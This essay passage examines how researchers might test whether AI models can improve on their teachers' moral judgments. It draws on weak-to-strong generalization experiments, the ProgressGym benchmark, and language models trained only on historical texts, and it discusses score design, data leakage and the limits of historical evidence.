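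The weaker judge can also be a machine. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small-scale analogy:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. The teacher labelled new examples and made many mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
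4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. It would have recovered none if it had only matched the teacher's 70%.

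| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

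Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On the language questions, giving students an extra reward for confidence in their own answers helped the largest ones most. With the weakest teacher, it raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS and covered justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. Burns and colleagues numbered the datasets in their charts instead of naming them, so readers can't tell how the students did on those four. The ChatGPT task is also close to a question of values, because its labels record people's preferences, and it had the worst results.

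### What the student copies

The students partly learned to reproduce their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers needed the correct labels to find that moment, and they call this cheating. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels recovered about 10 points less. A developer who has only present moral judgments has the same problem, because she has no better labels for detecting when the model has started to learn her raters' mistakes.

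Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few of the most successful experiments, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the teacher's labels, although it had trained only on the teacher's. A model that had surpassed its human judges would show the same pattern. Burns and colleagues could recognise the improvement because they had the correct labels to compare against.

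"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why its results may be too optimistic about future systems. Language models learn from human writing, so they may copy people's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. The student models had also probably seen human-level answers in pretraining, so the weak teacher may only have drawn out what they already knew. The paper partly addresses the second concern by showing that an image model pretrained without labels still did much better than its weak teacher. But classifying photographs is very different from moral insight, and people knew the right answers in that test too.

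The reward for confidence is harder to justify in ethics. It encourages a student to keep its own answer when the teacher disagrees, which is useful if the student is usually right in those cases, but it would also encourage a model to keep a confident prejudice. On the chess puzzles, some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same models with no teacher, so a moral version of the experiment should always include an untrained copy for comparison.

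A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training goal. It also warns against training a student too long on weak labels. For tasks that predict a quantity, it proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If those assumptions held in ethics, disagreement with the panel would measure progress. But a model that changes its verdicts at random also disagrees more, so the assumptions must exclude such models. Excluding them in ethics would require knowing which disagreements were improvements.

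A moral experiment could use people at both levels. Suppose quick verdicts match a panel's slow verdicts on 80% of cases, a model trained on slow verdicts matches them on 90%, and a model trained on quick verdicts matches them on 84%. The model trained on quick verdicts has then recovered 4 of the 10 points between the quick verdicts and the model trained on slow ones. Burns and colleagues also suggest using third-graders as the teachers. If the children condemn anyone who breaks a vase, even by accident, researchers could test whether a model trained on their verdicts learns to excuse accidents. It probably would, since it has also been trained on what adults write about accidents.

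A good result would show that a model can do better than the people who taught it, up to the level of the judgments used for scoring. Those judgments are the crowdworkers' labels on ETHICS and the slow panel's answers in the quick-and-slow version. A model that corrected the scorers' mistakes would still lose points.

### Nine centuries of moral change

History provides old judgments together with the ones that replaced them. In principle, researchers could train a model on texts from before a certain date, let it criticise and revise its moral views, and check whether it moves towards what people came to think later.

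Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, the best-known set of tools for work of this kind. They worried that AI systems would entrench the moral mistakes of their time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for its people. To describe a model's values, they asked it 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarised its answers in 19 numbers. They compared two models by the cosine similarity of those numbers, which is 1 when the two sets of numbers are in the same proportions.

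An AI system then went through the centuries in order, learning from the preferences of each century's model. In one task it had to match the current century, and in another it scored higher for resembling later ones. Some methods trained on the current preferences, while others projected past changes forward and trained on the result. The table gives the best score for each approach, using either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that needs no reward model.

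| Approach | Matching the present (maximum 8), reinforcement learning | Matching the present, DPO | Resembling the future (maximum 45), reinforcement learning | Resembling the future, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on current preferences | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Project past changes forward | 6.8 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 |

A method that did not try to predict the future scored highest for resembling it. Projection did help with reinforcement learning, where some of the other runs left the model unable to answer properly. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

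High similarity scores are also easy to get. Suppose one model puts mercy before loyalty 60% of the time and honesty before kindness 40% of the time, and a second model does so 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. They have opposite priorities, but their similarity score is 0.92.

The models that stand in for past people are the weakest part. Qiu and colleagues started with Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and trained it further on old texts, which another modern model had cleaned and translated into modern English. The "13th-century" model had therefore already been trained on an enormous amount of 21st-century writing, and the researchers acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The texts themselves seem more informative. An analysis of their content found that religion was most prominent in the 16th century, the time of the Reformation, and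 declined sharply after the 17th.

*ProgressGym* also gives its systems each new century's preferences and has them either follow those preferences or continue the trend, which doesn't test moral reflection. Qiu and colleagues point out that this approach can strengthen existing moral ideas but doesn't explain how new ones arise, and they suggest that AI systems capable of moral philosophy might do better at that.

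### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers have since trained models from scratch on old writing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 texts, says that such a model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". Small models of this kind are cheap to train. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes one trained on books from 1880 to 1914 for an estimated $1,440. That model imitated the period's style much better than a modern model did, but its writing was less coherent.

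In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, on texts from 1700 to 1913. They also compared several such models on easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Dates of its texts | Parameters | Science questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
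| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

Some of the difference may come from modern wording and knowledge, but these models are clearly weak. If one of them reflected on women's right to vote and made no progress, the cause might be poor reasoning in general.

Later knowledge also gets into the training texts easily. Scanned books contain library stamps and notes by modern editors, and an early version of TimeCapsuleLLM produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie correctly identified who was US president in 1936, although its texts were supposed to end in 1930. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas, because developers usually use examples from modern people or AI. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such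 as "the". Modern AI still wrote the first thousand questions and helped choose which examples to keep, so it may have influenced the model somewhat.

To check for leaks, they measured how surprised models were by descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Historical models found events after their cut-off more surprising, while a modern model's surprise changed little with the date. A moral experiment could repeat this check after every round of self-improvement. If a 1913 model's views on votes for women become more modern and it also becomes less surprised by the First World War, it has probably picked up later information. The loop should also use only the historical model's own criticisms, since a modern model as judge could reward modern opinions.

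No known study has run that experiment. Even a success would need careful interpretation, because the arguments that later won were often in print before the cut-off. By 1913 people had been arguing for decades about whether women should vote, and women in New Zealand had been voting for twenty years. A model that moved towards equal voting rights might have picked the better side of an existing argument. That would be useful evidence about self-improvement, but it wouldn't show that the model could find a moral idea nobody had yet proposed.

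### How much evidence history contains

Suppose a historical model's reflection moves it towards the later view on eight of ten issues. If each move were an independent coin toss, it would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But moral changes aren't independent. Campaigns against slavery and for women's votes, for example, shared supporters and arguments. If the ten issues amount to only four independent ones, even four successes out of four would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

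Qiu and colleagues similarly note that human history is a single sequence of events. Models trained in other languages would help somewhat, but Polish writers read French and German books, so a Polish result wouldn't be fully independent of a French one. Thousands of test questions can't solve this problem if they all concern the same few changes. The surviving texts are also a poor sample of past opinion. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard's library, and the people most hurt by an injustice probably wrote few of them.

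Moral opinion can also get worse over time. Between 1900 and 1925, many educated people in Britain and the United States came to support eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. A model trained on texts up to 1900 and scored against the opinions of 1925 would have earned a higher score by coming to support eugenics. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral, but a score that rises with resemblance to later centuries counts later views as better.

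Carlsmith explains why this problem is worse in ethics than in forecasting. Someone who predicts an election eventually learns whether they were right, and researchers who can't wait for the results of long-term forecasts can grade short-term or older ones. Ethics never provides that kind of feedback. We can see that a consensus changed, but whether the new one is right is a separate question, and to Carlsmith it feels "much less like 'ground truth'". Unlike an election result, which doesn't depend on what the forecasters think of it, a moral consensus consists of people's opinions and can change because of a war, a new source of wealth or a successful campaign.

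Some changes in moral judgment nevertheless deserve more trust than others. When people give up a practice because the factual claims used to justify it turned out to be false, or because they had to listen to those it harmed, we have a reason to think they corrected a mistake. Developers could limit the held-out set to changes of that kind, plus some that a good model should resist, such as the rise of eugenics. A model that merely adopted whatever views became popular would fail on the second group.

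With that selection, a historical test can measure a model against our opinions instead of those of 1850 or 1913. It could show that a method of reflection moved a model beyond the common views of its own time. But people today decide which changes were corrections, so a model that went further than we have would still lose points. Questions that remain open, such as what people owe to animals, have no later verdict to hold out.
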